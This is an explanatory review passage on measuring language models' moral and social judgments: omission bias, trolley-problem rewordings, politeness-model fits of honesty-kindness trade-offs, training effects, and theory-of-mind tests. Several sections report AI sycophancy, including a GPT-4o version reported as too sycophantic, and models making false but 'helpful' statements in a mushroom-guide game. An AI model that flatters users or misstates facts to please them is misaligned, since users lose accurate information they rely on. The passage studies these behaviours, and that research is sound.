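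The prompt that asked models to imagine the default reversed described the problem most directly, but it made the problem much worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model asked for a tentative answer gives a cautious "no" and then rationalises it, whereas a model that first works out its moral position can apply it to both versions. The averages fit this explanation, but not every model does. Stating a principle first raised Llama-3.1-8B's omission-bias rate from 49% to 90%.

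Their check of the written reasoning also gives the account only limited support. They followed 517 pairs in which a model had answered "no" twice and then answered again after thinking step by step. Of these, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 changed to "yes" twice. Language about moral principles appeared in 61% of the pairs that became consistent, but also in 62% of those that changed to "yes" twice.

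### Trolley-style preferences and rewording

Earlier studies measured models' moral preferences without pairing questions in opposite framings. The best-known line of work uses the Moral Machine, an experiment about which people a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Kazuhiro Takemoto (2024) gave its scenarios to four language models, and Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) extended the comparison to many more in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. The scenarios vary several details at once, and the later study estimates how much each of nine details affects a model's choices, a measure called the average marginal component effect (AMCE). These details include how many people are saved, whether they are pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car has to swerve.

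Varying many details of a scenario does not remove the effects of how the question is asked. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that the same model's preferences in such scenarios changed with the language of the prompt. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier moral-judgment studies and found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the answers. They concluded that the earlier findings could not be upheld.

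Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, shows that testing a model with a single wording can mislead. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had reported that the reasoning model o1-mini was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person for five. Their prompt said "You know the Trolley Problem" and asked "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich found that GPT-4o answered "yes" to that wording 14% of the time and "no" 17% of the time, and otherwise refused or gave no clear answer. It said "yes" every time when the prompt described the situation in full, and 99% of the time when the question was whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, so the original result had mostly measured GPT-4o's reluctance to give advice.

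Some of the rewordings change the question. An act can be permissible without being what someone should do, and GPT-4o-mini's answers to the footbridge dilemma fit that distinction: 92% called the push permissible, but at most 7% recommended it. Paired framings should therefore ask for a decision, because a respondent can coherently say that both having the deer euthanised and leaving it alone are permissible. But the distinction can't explain why o3-mini recommended the push 2% of the time when the prompt named the footbridge dilemma and 71% when the prompt described it. Most of o3-mini's replies to the prompt that named the dilemma were refusals.

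GPT-4o-mini also said "yes" to every wording of the trolley problem, including one that reversed what "yes" and "no" meant. On OMIT, however, it had one of the strongest biases towards "no". A bias measured on one set of dilemmas therefore can't be used to correct results on another, so researchers have to balance the wording within each study.

A model's answers can change even when the wording doesn't. Himmelreich asked the same dated version of GPT-4o the original trolley question on 5 March and again on 14 March 2026, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. He suspects that OpenAI changed a safety filter outside the model. Researchers who ask the opposite framings in different weeks could mistake such a change for a bias, so they should ask both versions of every dilemma in the same session, in mixed order.

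## Estimating value trade-offs with a model of polite speech

Paired framings show whether a respondent leans towards one kind of answer, such as not acting, but many everyday questions set two goals against each other. When a friend asks about a bad cake, for example, the speaker must choose between hurting them with the truth and misleading them to be kind. A value trade-off is the relative weight that a respondent's choices give to competing goals. Factor effects are simpler to measure, but they would show only that people describe the cake differently when they want to be kind, not how they weigh kindness against honesty. Estimating that weighting requires a cognitive model of how speakers choose their words based on their goals.

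### What people say about bad work

In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) built such a model and tested it on 202 people in the United States. In one of their stories, Bob has given a poem recital and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems, how it was. The participant learns how Ann privately rated the recital, from zero to three hearts, and whether she wants to be informative, kind or both. The participant then puts together Ann's reply by choosing "It was" or "It wasn't", followed by "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing", which makes eight possible replies. Each participant answered 12 questions, one for every combination of goal and rating.

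When Ann thought the poem was bad and wanted to be both informative and kind, people chose more negated phrases, such as "It wasn't terrible", than when she had only one of those goals. This compromise is odd because the phrase is false if the poem really was terrible, and "It was amazing" would please Bob more.

### How the politeness model works

The politeness model belongs to the rational speech act framework, in which speakers choose words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and listeners interpret words by considering why a speaker would choose them. Yoon and colleagues derive a polite reply in four steps.

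They start with a literal listener, who takes every phrase at face value:

P_L0(rating | phrase) ∝ (how well the phrase literally describes the rating) × P(rating)

A separate group of 51 people supplied the literal meanings by judging which phrases fit which ratings. In an example with invented numbers, a cake deserves one star out of five, and the literal listener initially considers all five ratings equally likely. After hearing "terrible", the listener assigns a probability of 2/3 to one star and 1/3 to two. After hearing "not amazing", the listener assigns 1/4 to each rating from one to four.

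Next comes a first-order speaker, who has two goals:

utility = φ × ln P_L0(true rating | phrase) + (1 − φ) × (average rating L0 expects after hearing the phrase)

The first part is informational utility, which rises with the probability the listener gives to the truth. The second part is social utility, which rises with how good the listener thinks the cake was, regardless of its actual quality. The mixture parameter φ (phi) runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about kindness, to 1, for one who cares only about information.

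| | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" |
|---|---|---|
| Informational utility | ln(2/3) = −0.41 | ln(1/4) = −1.39 |
| Social utility | 1.33 | 2.50 |
| Total if φ = 0.8 | −0.06 | −0.61 |
| Total if φ = 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

The speaker usually picks the phrase with the higher total, but not always:

P(phrase) ∝ exp(α × utility)

With α (alpha) set to 1, a speaker with a φ of 0.8 favours "terrible" by 63% to 37%, and a speaker with a φ of 0.4 favours "not amazing" by 58% to 42%. The preferred phrase depends on φ and switches at a φ of about 0.54. Raising α to 5 makes the speaker pick the preferred phrase more consistently, turning the 63–37 split into 94–6.

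The third step is a pragmatic listener, who knows that speakers are sometimes just being nice. This listener works out the rating and the speaker's φ together:

P_L1(rating, φ | phrase) ∝ P_S1(phrase | rating, φ) × P(rating) × P(φ)

Suppose the speaker has only these two phrases and φ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4. Suppose also that the cake deserves at most four stars, since neither phrase fits five. Hearing "terrible" raises the listener's probability that φ is 0.8 from 50% to 59%, while hearing "not amazing" instead lowers it to 47%. The listener can therefore learn something about the speaker, as well as the cake, from the choice of phrase.

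Finally, a second-order speaker anticipates these inferences, and so has a third goal of making a particular impression:

informational utility = ln P_L1(true rating | phrase)

social utility = average rating L1 expects after hearing the phrase

presentational utility = ln P_L1(φ | phrase)

total utility = ω_inf × informational + ω_soc × social + ω_pre × presentational

The three weights, written ω (omega), add up to 1, and α again controls how consistently the speaker picks the best phrase. Yoon and colleagues also subtract a small penalty for longer phrases.

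At this step, the meaning of φ changes to the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants the listener to see, which may differ from how much the speaker cares about either. Because φ now affects only presentational utility, it makes no difference to what the speaker says if ω_pre is zero, and so cannot be estimated from the speaker's choices in that case.

The presentational goal explains why a speaker would say "It wasn't terrible". In the model, a speaker who wants to look honest is blunt, and one who wants to look kind is overly positive. Only a speaker who wants to look both honest and kind has a reason to prefer the vague phrase.

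### The weights that fit people

Yoon and colleagues estimated the parameters from people's choices and compared the full model with versions that left out one or two goals. The full model explained 97% of the variation in how often people chose each phrase. The figure was 96% without social utility, 92% without presentational utility, and 83% with informational utility alone. All of these figures are inflated because people almost never chose some of the phrases, and predicting those near-zero rates raises the share of variation explained.

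The researchers therefore relied on Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under each model, averaged over all the parameter values the model allows. This penalises models flexible enough to fit almost any data. The data were at least 50,000 times more probable under the full model than under the next best. Only the full model reproduced people's strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when the work was awful and the speaker had both goals.

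The table gives the best-fitting values for the full model and for the version without social utility.

| Goals in the model | Ann's stated goal | ω_inf | ω_soc | ω_pre | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| | Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| | Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Informational and presentational | Informative | 0.77 | – | 0.23 | 0.33 |
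| | Kind | 0.66 | – | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| | Both | 0.64 | – | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Leaving out social utility hardly changes the variance explained, but it greatly changes the estimates of the speaker's parameters. When Ann wants to be kind, φ falls from 0.37 to 0.04, and the weight on information rises from 0.25 to 0.66. The Bayes factor is a good reason to prefer the full model for people, but a different model may best fit a language model's answers, so a researcher has to repeat the comparison.

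Yoon and colleagues did not test every rival explanation. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* treats polite speech as a weighted combination of what serves the speaker's purpose and what the community conventionally says. If that is right, some of what the politeness model attributes to goals comes from convention. This possibility matters even more for language models, because they learn from an enormous record of what people conventionally say.

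### Fitting the model to language models' answers

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Murthy, Zhao and colleagues gave Yoon and colleagues' stories to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and to two families of open models. They replaced the hearts with a scale of one to five stars, which is more common in online reviews, and offered the eight phrases as lettered options in random order. They asked each question in three ways: what a character would say, what "you" would say, and what "I" should say. The last is closest to a user asking an assistant for advice.

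A model that calls a three-star cake "good" may be flattering the baker, or it may count three stars as good. To separate these possibilities, Murthy and colleagues asked each model whether a speaker who gave the cake a particular rating thought it was, for example, "not bad". They asked this 52 times for every combination of phrase and rating, and used the answers as the phrases' literal meanings for that model.

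For the main task they used 13 stories with 10 combinations of names, or 130 questions per star rating, and kept a fifth of them for a later check. The remaining 104 answers became counts. If a model chose "not good" for 32.3% of one-star creations, the count was 34. They then looked for the parameter values that made the counts most probable:

P(φ, α, ω | counts) ∝ P(φ, α, ω) × Π P_S2(phrase | rating; φ, α, ω)^count

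The product runs over every phrase and rating. All values started out equally probable, and the result is a range of plausible values for each parameter. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 104 answers as independent although they come from only 13 stories. If answers to the same story had a correlation of 0.27, the figure used earlier for repeated prompts, the 104 answers would provide about as much information as 36 independent ones.

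The fitted parameters had an average squared error of 0.03 on the held-out answers, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn parameters. The fit therefore captured something real, but random parameters are a weak baseline. If the error is measured on choice probabilities, as it seems to be, the predictions were typically off by about 17 percentage points per phrase. It would be much more informative to compare the fit with simpler models, as Yoon and colleagues did for people, or with a model that has no goals and just picks the phrase that best fits the rating.

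Parameter recovery is another useful check. The researcher picks some parameter values, simulates answers from them, fits the model to those answers and sees whether the fit recovers the original values. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) did this for a different model, which describes how people learn others' values. That model had seven parameters. The recovered values had a correlation of only 0.63 with the true ones, and the fit recovered some parameters much better than others. The politeness model has fewer parameters, but they interact, and Murthy and colleagues warn that a model this complex can make robust inferences difficult.

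The estimates of α averaged 3.5 for Anthropic's models, 4.8 for OpenAI's and 6.2 for Google's. Murthy and colleagues take values above 1 as a sign that the fitted goals affect the choices. That is reasonable if it means only that the choices are far from random, but 1 is not a special threshold. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) notes that α generally has no direct theoretical interpretation, and that it trades off against the number of reasoning steps in the model. A researcher could therefore get a similar fit from a simpler speaker with a different α.

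### The effect of reasoning

With no stated goal, reasoning models had a higher φ than models that answered directly, by an average of 0.23 at low reasoning effort and 0.21 at medium effort. The weight on information, ω_inf, was also higher for the Anthropic and OpenAI reasoning models, but the difference was not significant for Google's. Murthy and colleagues conclude that reasoning models favour information over kindness.

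The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, however, because each company's model also changed between conditions. Anthropic's changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet without reasoning to Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low and medium effort, OpenAI's from ChatGPT-4o to o4-mini, and Google's from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Any difference in training between the older and newer models could have raised φ. The paper's description of its methods gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the Anthropic model without reasoning, but its results section refers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its list of exact versions confirms that it was the October 2024 version of that model. The only comparison within a single model is between low and medium effort, where φ did not differ significantly (p = 0.63), even though medium effort allowed Claude eight times as many tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with reasoning off,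 so a direct test was possible.

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, did compare the same models with and without written reasoning, using a different game. The model plays a guide who helps tourists choose mushrooms. Each colour and pattern adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's tastiness, and the guide can say one thing about one feature. "Spots are +2" is false if spots are really worth +1, but it may still lead the tourist to the best mushroom. Liu and colleagues fitted a single weight, λ (lambda):

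utility = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

where helpfulness is how good a mushroom the tourist can expect to end up with. When the guide could say anything about any feature, writing out its reasoning raised λ from 0.68 to 0.90 for Llama 2 Chat and from 0.50 to 0.85 for Mixtral Instruct. For GPT-4 it made almost no difference (0.35 and 0.32). In most of the models, reasoning led to more false statements, and many of them were helpful ones.

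This result and Murthy and colleagues' could both hold, although reasoning seems to favour information in one study and to reduce honesty somewhat in the other. The tasks differ, with one about helping a tourist find a good mushroom and the other about sparing a baker's feelings. A model that reasons about what the listener needs to know could show both effects. "Reasoning makes models more honest" would be a poor summary of either study. All the models in both studies are now old.

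### The effect of stated goals

Murthy and colleagues also gave the models the three goals from the human study. The informative goal sharply raised ω_inf and φ. The goal of making someone feel good lowered both and raised ω_pre. With both goals, φ was more balanced than in the models' default answers, which leaned heavily towards information. The shifts were similar across the three companies' models and much larger than in people, whose φ ranged only from 0.36 to 0.49.

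The order of the ω_inf values across goals was similar to that in people, but the other two weights differed from the human pattern. In people, the presentational weight is lowest when the goal is to be kind (0.44) and highest when it is to be informative (0.62). In the language models, the goal of making someone feel good raised this weight.

The models may have reacted more strongly than people partly because their instructions were stronger. People read that Ann wanted to make Bob feel good "but not necessarily give informative feedback", which allows her to neglect information. The language models read that the speaker wanted to make the listener feel good "rather than give informative feedback", which means the speaker should give up information, and a system prompt repeated this goal. A fair comparison would need people to respond to the models' wording, just as reworded moral scenarios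 need new human ratings.

The change of scale also makes it unsafe to compare the numbers for language models directly with those for people. Social utility is measured in stars or hearts, so its size depends on the length of the scale. Hearts run from zero to three, a range of three units, while stars run from one to five, a range of four. If each star in the cake example were worth three-quarters of a unit, a speaker equally likely to say "terrible" and "not amazing" would have a φ of about 0.47 instead of 0.54, with no change in what they say. Murthy and colleagues also drop the penalty for longer phrases, which is sensible for lettered options but is another difference from the human fit. Comparisons between language models, or between prompts given to the same model, don't have these problems.

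### A proposed signature of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Murthy and colleagues propose that it would appear in the fitted parameters as low φ, high ω_pre, low ω_inf and low ω_soc. These values describe a speaker who tries hard to look kind but cares little about the truth or the listener's feelings. They found this pattern in all three companies' models when the stated goal was to make someone feel good. The sharpest change was between the models without reasoning and those with low reasoning effort, but these were different models.

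The models showed this pattern because they were instructed in a system prompt to put the listener's feelings first, so a model that told a baker what she wanted to hear was following instructions. The same pattern would be worrying without such a prompt, but in that case the models leaned towards being informative. Murthy and colleagues suggest testing for the pattern in models that developers have deliberately trained to be sycophantic. Until someone does, the pattern is only a hypothesis about what sycophancy would look like and can't be used to detect it.

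The parameters may also fail to distinguish caring about the listener's feelings from only wanting to look kind. In Yoon and colleagues' model, both kinds of speaker prefer "It was amazing". If a language model says "amazing" about everything, its answers fit a high ω_soc about as well as they fit a high ω_pre with a low φ. Only its preferences among the less favoured phrases could distinguish the two, and language models often give the same answer so consistently that these preferences hardly show.

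Researchers also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a model is sycophantic only when it shifts towards something the user has signalled and its response gets worse as a result, so warmth and politeness alone don't qualify. In the cake stories, the baker only asks a question and gives no opinion to agree with. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement with a user's false claim and exaggerated praise of the user as separate behaviours, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom measured explicit praise. The cake task is closer to measuring praise than agreement, so even a well-tested signature from it might reveal nothing about sycophancy in which a model drops a moral verdict because the user objects.

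### Eight training runs

To see where the weights come from, Murthy and colleagues also trained open models and fitted the politeness model at intervals during training. Their eight runs covered every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two feedback datasets (UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF) and two training methods (DPO and PPO). UltraFeedback contains machine-generated ratings that emphasise truthfulness and following instructions. HH-RLHF contains human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, whereas PPO has the model generate replies and trains it on the scores a separate reward model gives them.

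The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Qwen ended with a higher weight on information and a lower presentational weight than Llama under every combination of feedback and method. As expected, UltraFeedback led to a higher ω_inf and HH-RLHF to a higher ω_soc, but the two models did not converge. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model and its pretraining data may matter more than the feedback or the method.

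One of the paper's results is an exception, because the starting model's effect on φ depended on the training method. With PPO, φ ended near 0.7 in all four runs, so the starting model made little difference, but with DPO, φ rose almost to 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama.

The design also favoured finding a strong effect of the starting model. Each run made only one pass through the feedback data at each of two stages, and the reward model used for PPO had learned from parts of both feedback sets, which would make the two sets' effects more alike. The study used only two starting models, which differ in many ways, so the gap can't be attributed to pretraining in particular. Both models had also already been through their developers' post-training, so the result doesn't conflict with Cheung and colleagues' finding that the assistant version of Llama 3.1 had biases that the pretrained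 version lacked.

### Eight phrases and free speech

Few people who dislike a cake would say only "It was bad" or "It wasn't amazing". They might praise the icing or ask about the recipe. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) ran the experiment first with the eight phrases and then with replies in the respondent's own words.

When choosing among the eight phrases, larger models matched people fairly well. The correlation with human choices was 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for Llama 3.3 70B, but 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.11 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. When the work was very poor and the speaker had both goals, Llama 3.3 preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad", as people do. However, where people spread their choices over several phrases, the models nearly always gave a single one, even at a temperature of 1 and with varied personas.

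With no stated goal, GPT-4o made almost the same choices as it did with the informative goal (a correlation of 0.99), which fits Murthy and colleagues' finding that models favour being informative by default. Yet OpenAI reported in 2025 that a version of GPT-4o had become too sycophantic. The studies may have used other versions, but the task could also miss sycophancy because it tells the model what the speaker really thinks. An assistant that reads a user's poem has to form its own opinion before choosing its words, and a tendency to flatter can distort that opinion.

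For the second experiment, 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote short replies to the same stories. Of the 1,248 replies, 527 evaluated the work with an adjective in the way the politeness model assumes, and 35 of those used negation. These negated evaluations, which the presentational goal was introduced to explain, made up less than 3% of all replies. They were most common for poor work, as Yoon and colleagues would predict, but people and models were also tactful in many other ways. For example, models often followed a compliment with a suggestion, which is both kind and informative. In the eight-phrase task, a speaker can only be more informative by being less kind, so part of the trade-off that the weights measure may come from limiting speakers to those phrases.

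In free replies, people hedged less as the work got better, while the models kept using hedges and indirect language even for good work, a difference that the menu can't show. Zhao and Hawkins worry that a listener could take such praise as fainter than the model's stated rating warranted. Other people still preferred the models' replies to human ones in 66% of comparisons. The reason is unclear, but Zhao and Hawkins suspect that the judges sometimes ignored the stated rating and goal and picked whatever sounded nicer. If so, their preferences are a poor measure of how well the replies balanced the two.

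The politeness model is difficult to extend to free replies because it has to compare each phrase with everything else the speaker could have said. Murthy and colleagues tried generating the alternatives with language models, but those from the smaller models did not cover the whole range of ratings. The researchers also had trouble using the probabilities of the generated phrases in the politeness model.

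### Whether fitted weights predict other behaviour

None of these studies tested whether a model with a high ω_inf gives franker feedback in ordinary conversation, and the closest evidence on fitted weights is discouraging. Liu and colleagues took a version of their mushroom game in which the guide either says a given sentence or stays silent, and replaced the mushrooms with houses in a new town or meals in a restaurant. The features, values and pay-offs kept the same structure, but λ for the GPT models shifted towards honesty. When the models answered without written reasoning, λ put almost all the weight on honesty. Since λ changed with the setting, there is little reason to expect a weight fitted to stories about cakes to describe how a model reviews a business plan.

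Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared value weights inferred from short and long answers to the same everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status, which sets values such as honesty and courage against privacy. They estimated the strength of 301 values from the choices in a model's short answers, using an algorithm designed to rate players in team games. For the long answers, they asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance and scored each value by how early it appeared. The two sets of estimates were only weakly correlated, though post-training improved the agreement a little. Some of the disagreement must come from noise, since many values appear in few dilemmas and the two scoring methods differ. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

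Questionnaire scores can also be a poor guide to how a model behaves. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard tests of sexism, racism and moral values, then had them do related tasks such as writing reference letters. The test scores correlated with one another much as they do in people, which would normally count in a test's favour, but their correlations with the models' behaviour on the tasks were weak or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its letters for women emphasised qualities such as a "warm and generous spirit". A direct question about women may trigger safety training that a request for a letter doesn't. The cake task is less exposed to this problem because the model is never asked about its values, but a question about an obviously bad cake is still easy to recognise as a test of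 tact.

Newer models show the same dependence on context. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on ten basic human values. Benevolence and tradition had higher priority in concrete conflicts than on a questionnaire for all ten models, while conformity had lower priority for nine. When the prompt assigned the model a role on one side of a conflict, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist, its expressed values moved towards that side. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the role favoured it, lower with no role, and lowest when the role opposed it. GPT-4o scored the answers, and its scores agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. A fitted weight therefore describes a model under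 a particular prompt, so researchers studying how an assistant treats its users have to fit the weight under the system prompt those users get.

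## What a human-like answer does and does not show

The politeness model describes a language model's choices as if they came from weighing one goal against another, but a good fit doesn't show that any such weighing took place. Likewise, human-like answers about false beliefs and blame don't show that a model reasoned as a person would. Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute over theory of mind comes from conflating whether a model gives the same answers as people (behaviour matching) with whether it reaches them by the same kind of process (computation matching).

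Suppose a person sees an action A and infers a mental state M by some process f, and a model sees the same action and infers M′ by a process f′:

M = f(A) and M′ = f′(A)

Behaviour matching means that the model gives the same answers as people (M = M′), and computation matching means that it uses the same process to reach them (f = f′). The same process will produce the same answers, but two different processes can also agree on every item anyone has tried.

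Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. Touching one's own forehead rather than the reflection counts as self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. This would not show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test never measured self-recognition in people, because the robot follows a rule that nobody has reason to attribute to children.

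A second test would quickly expose this robot, because it would also touch its forehead when it saw a red dot on the wall. Designing a test that distinguishes the rival processes is harder for a language model, because nobody has a list of the rules it might have learned.

Researchers also disagree about how people infer what others are thinking. One classic account is that people have something like a theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions, and use it to reason from actions back to beliefs. Others propose that people imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read some mental states directly from visible cues. Hu and colleagues therefore treat "the model has a theory of this kind" as a further, more specific claim than "the model uses the same process as people".

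### Four views of what a pass means

Michal Kosinski argues in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) that the tests should count as evidence for machines as they do for children. People credit a four-year-old with understanding Sally's mistake without inspecting her neurons, so anyone who rejects the same answer from a machine should explain why. The tests were also strict. A respondent who answered the question about the character's belief by tossing a coin would have only a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight versions of a story right. If passing such tests isn't enough, Kosinski argues, the tests themselves need re-examining, and psychologists may have to give them up.

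Kosinski also offers a reason why the ability might appear in a system that only learned to predict text. In PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), he says that people's language reflects their reasoning, personality and emotions, so a model that predicts their next word must model those processes. "Must" is too strong, because training favours whatever reduces prediction errors, and a rough cue can do that. For example, treating "thinks" as a sign of a mistaken belief probably helps to predict ordinary sentences, but it produces wrong answers when the character saw everything.

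*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) argues that we can keep using theory-of-mind tests without accepting that a model that passes them has a theory of mind. People judge other minds partly by what they know about how their behaviour came about. We can ignore "have a nice day" from a recording triggered by a sensor, but ignoring the same words from a person would be rude. Children receive orders of magnitude less input than a language model, and there is reason to think they are structured differently, so the test stays valid for children however models perform on it.

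Ullman compares a model that passes only the familiar stories to a machine that gets 100 easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. A general method of multiplying would have handled both, so the one failure is more informative than the 100 successes. The comparison is weaker for stories, because people make mistakes on them too. Hu and colleagues report that people also did worse on altered stories of this kind than on the originals when Strachan and colleagues tested them, though models did significantly worse than people. A failure can also have a narrow cause. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story a little at a time and, much like Gandhi and colleagues, traced many failures to models not making a common-sense inference.

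Ullman's position could make it impossible for any behaviour to count in a machine's favour. He doesn't intend that, since he thinks silicon could in principle reproduce any human mental ability, but he leaves open how much evidence should overturn his initial presumption that machines lack such abilities. In a later paper, Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend tests built around the computation itself. One example is the AGENT benchmark, in which a system might learn from scenes of a character crossing a bridge to avoid walking around a pit, then be tested on a scene where the character goes through a hole in a barrier. The scenes look different, but both rely on the principle that people avoid wasted effort.

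In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests measure the wrong thing. They distinguish literal theory of mind, predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, acting well in response to them. They had language models play matrix games against very simple partners. In these games, each player picks a move and a table of pay-offs determines what both receive. Some models did well on the literal measure and poorly on the functional one, and the reverse also occurred. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

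This is the most practical of the four views, because a user benefits only if an assistant acts on what it can infer. But good play doesn't establish theory of mind either. If a partner always makes the same move, a player can win by counting moves, without representing what the partner believes or wants.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) object to treating the human way of doing something as the only real way, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. They also describe auxiliary oversight, which is overlooking a test's auxiliary demands. The interpretation of both successes and failures is therefore open to revision. The objection to mechanistic chauvinism is strongest when researchers require a model to make human errors. GPT-5 showed no curse of knowledge in the violin story, and it would be odd to deny that it understood Alice's belief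 because it predicted her search too accurately. The objection is weaker when the claim is specifically that a model reasons like people, since the human process is then part of the claim.

If a model passes because it has a general ability, it should also succeed at unfamiliar tasks that need that ability, but if it passes because it is familiar with a type of story, it should do worse as the story's surface details change. Riemer and colleagues would expect that a model could answer well without acting well, and Millière and Rathkopf would accept an unfamiliar mechanism if it worked.

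### Whether the answers fit together

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested for a general ability, whether or not it resembled the human one. They reasoned that a theory of how minds produce actions should make sensible predictions, apply across settings, and infer mental states from actions in a way that is consistent with those predictions. They queried GPT-4o in November 2024, so the results describe an old, non-reasoning model.

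In the first task, Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt states what is really in each container, what Jason believes is in each, and which fruits he likes. The model then predicts which container he will open. There are 9 combinations of true contents, 9 of beliefs and 3 of likes (he can't dislike both fruits), which makes 243 prompts. The true contents should not affect the prediction, because Jason can't see them.

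Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's probabilities with several sets of rules. The full set combined beliefs, desires and the effort of walking, as people are thought to do, and the others left something out. GPT-4o agreed best with the full set. The task is easy, though. Jason should cross the room only if he dislikes one fruit, thinks the box holds nothing else, and thinks the basket holds some of the fruit he likes. This is true of

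(2/3) × (1/3) × (2/3) = 4/27

or about 15% of the prompts, so a model that always said "box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o did better than that, which means it responded to at least some of the exceptions.

The second task kept the structure and changed the setting to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each is action, romance or both. The character doesn't know the films' genres but has beliefs about them. Every prompt in one task corresponds to a prompt in the other, so a respondent applying the same principles to both tasks should answer corresponding prompts alike. The table shows how well GPT-4o's answers to one task predicted its answers to the other.

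| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| The beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| The desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 |

The tasks are not quite equivalent, however. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a box that holds both, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of an action-romance film. So a person might reasonably open the nearer box but wait for the later film. A coherent respondent who did so would answer differently in 18 of the 243 cases. Because so few answers favour the more distant option, those 18 would lower the correlation for actions from 1 to about 0.78. GPT-4o's 0.48 is well below that, so its failure to carry over is probably real, though smaller than a comparison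 with 1 suggests.

The last test was whether GPT-4o's inferences agreed with its own predictions. By Bayes' rule, they should satisfy

P(beliefs, desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more lenient standard, under which the model's inferences can be wrong about people but must be consistent with its own predictions. For example, if the model infers that a man who waited for the later film likes action, it should predict that he waits when a prompt states that he likes action. GPT-4o fell short on both standards, but people might not be perfectly consistent either, as their trouble with BigToM's backward questions suggests. Muchovej and colleagues report no human answers to their tasks, so it is unknown how far GPT-4o falls short of people.

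### Using a belief as well as reporting it

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) ask three questions about each story. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The last two require the respondent to consider whether Mary knows about the mould without being prompted to. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three trained annotators all accepted. They tested 21 models, eventually including GPT-5. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on each question.

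| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

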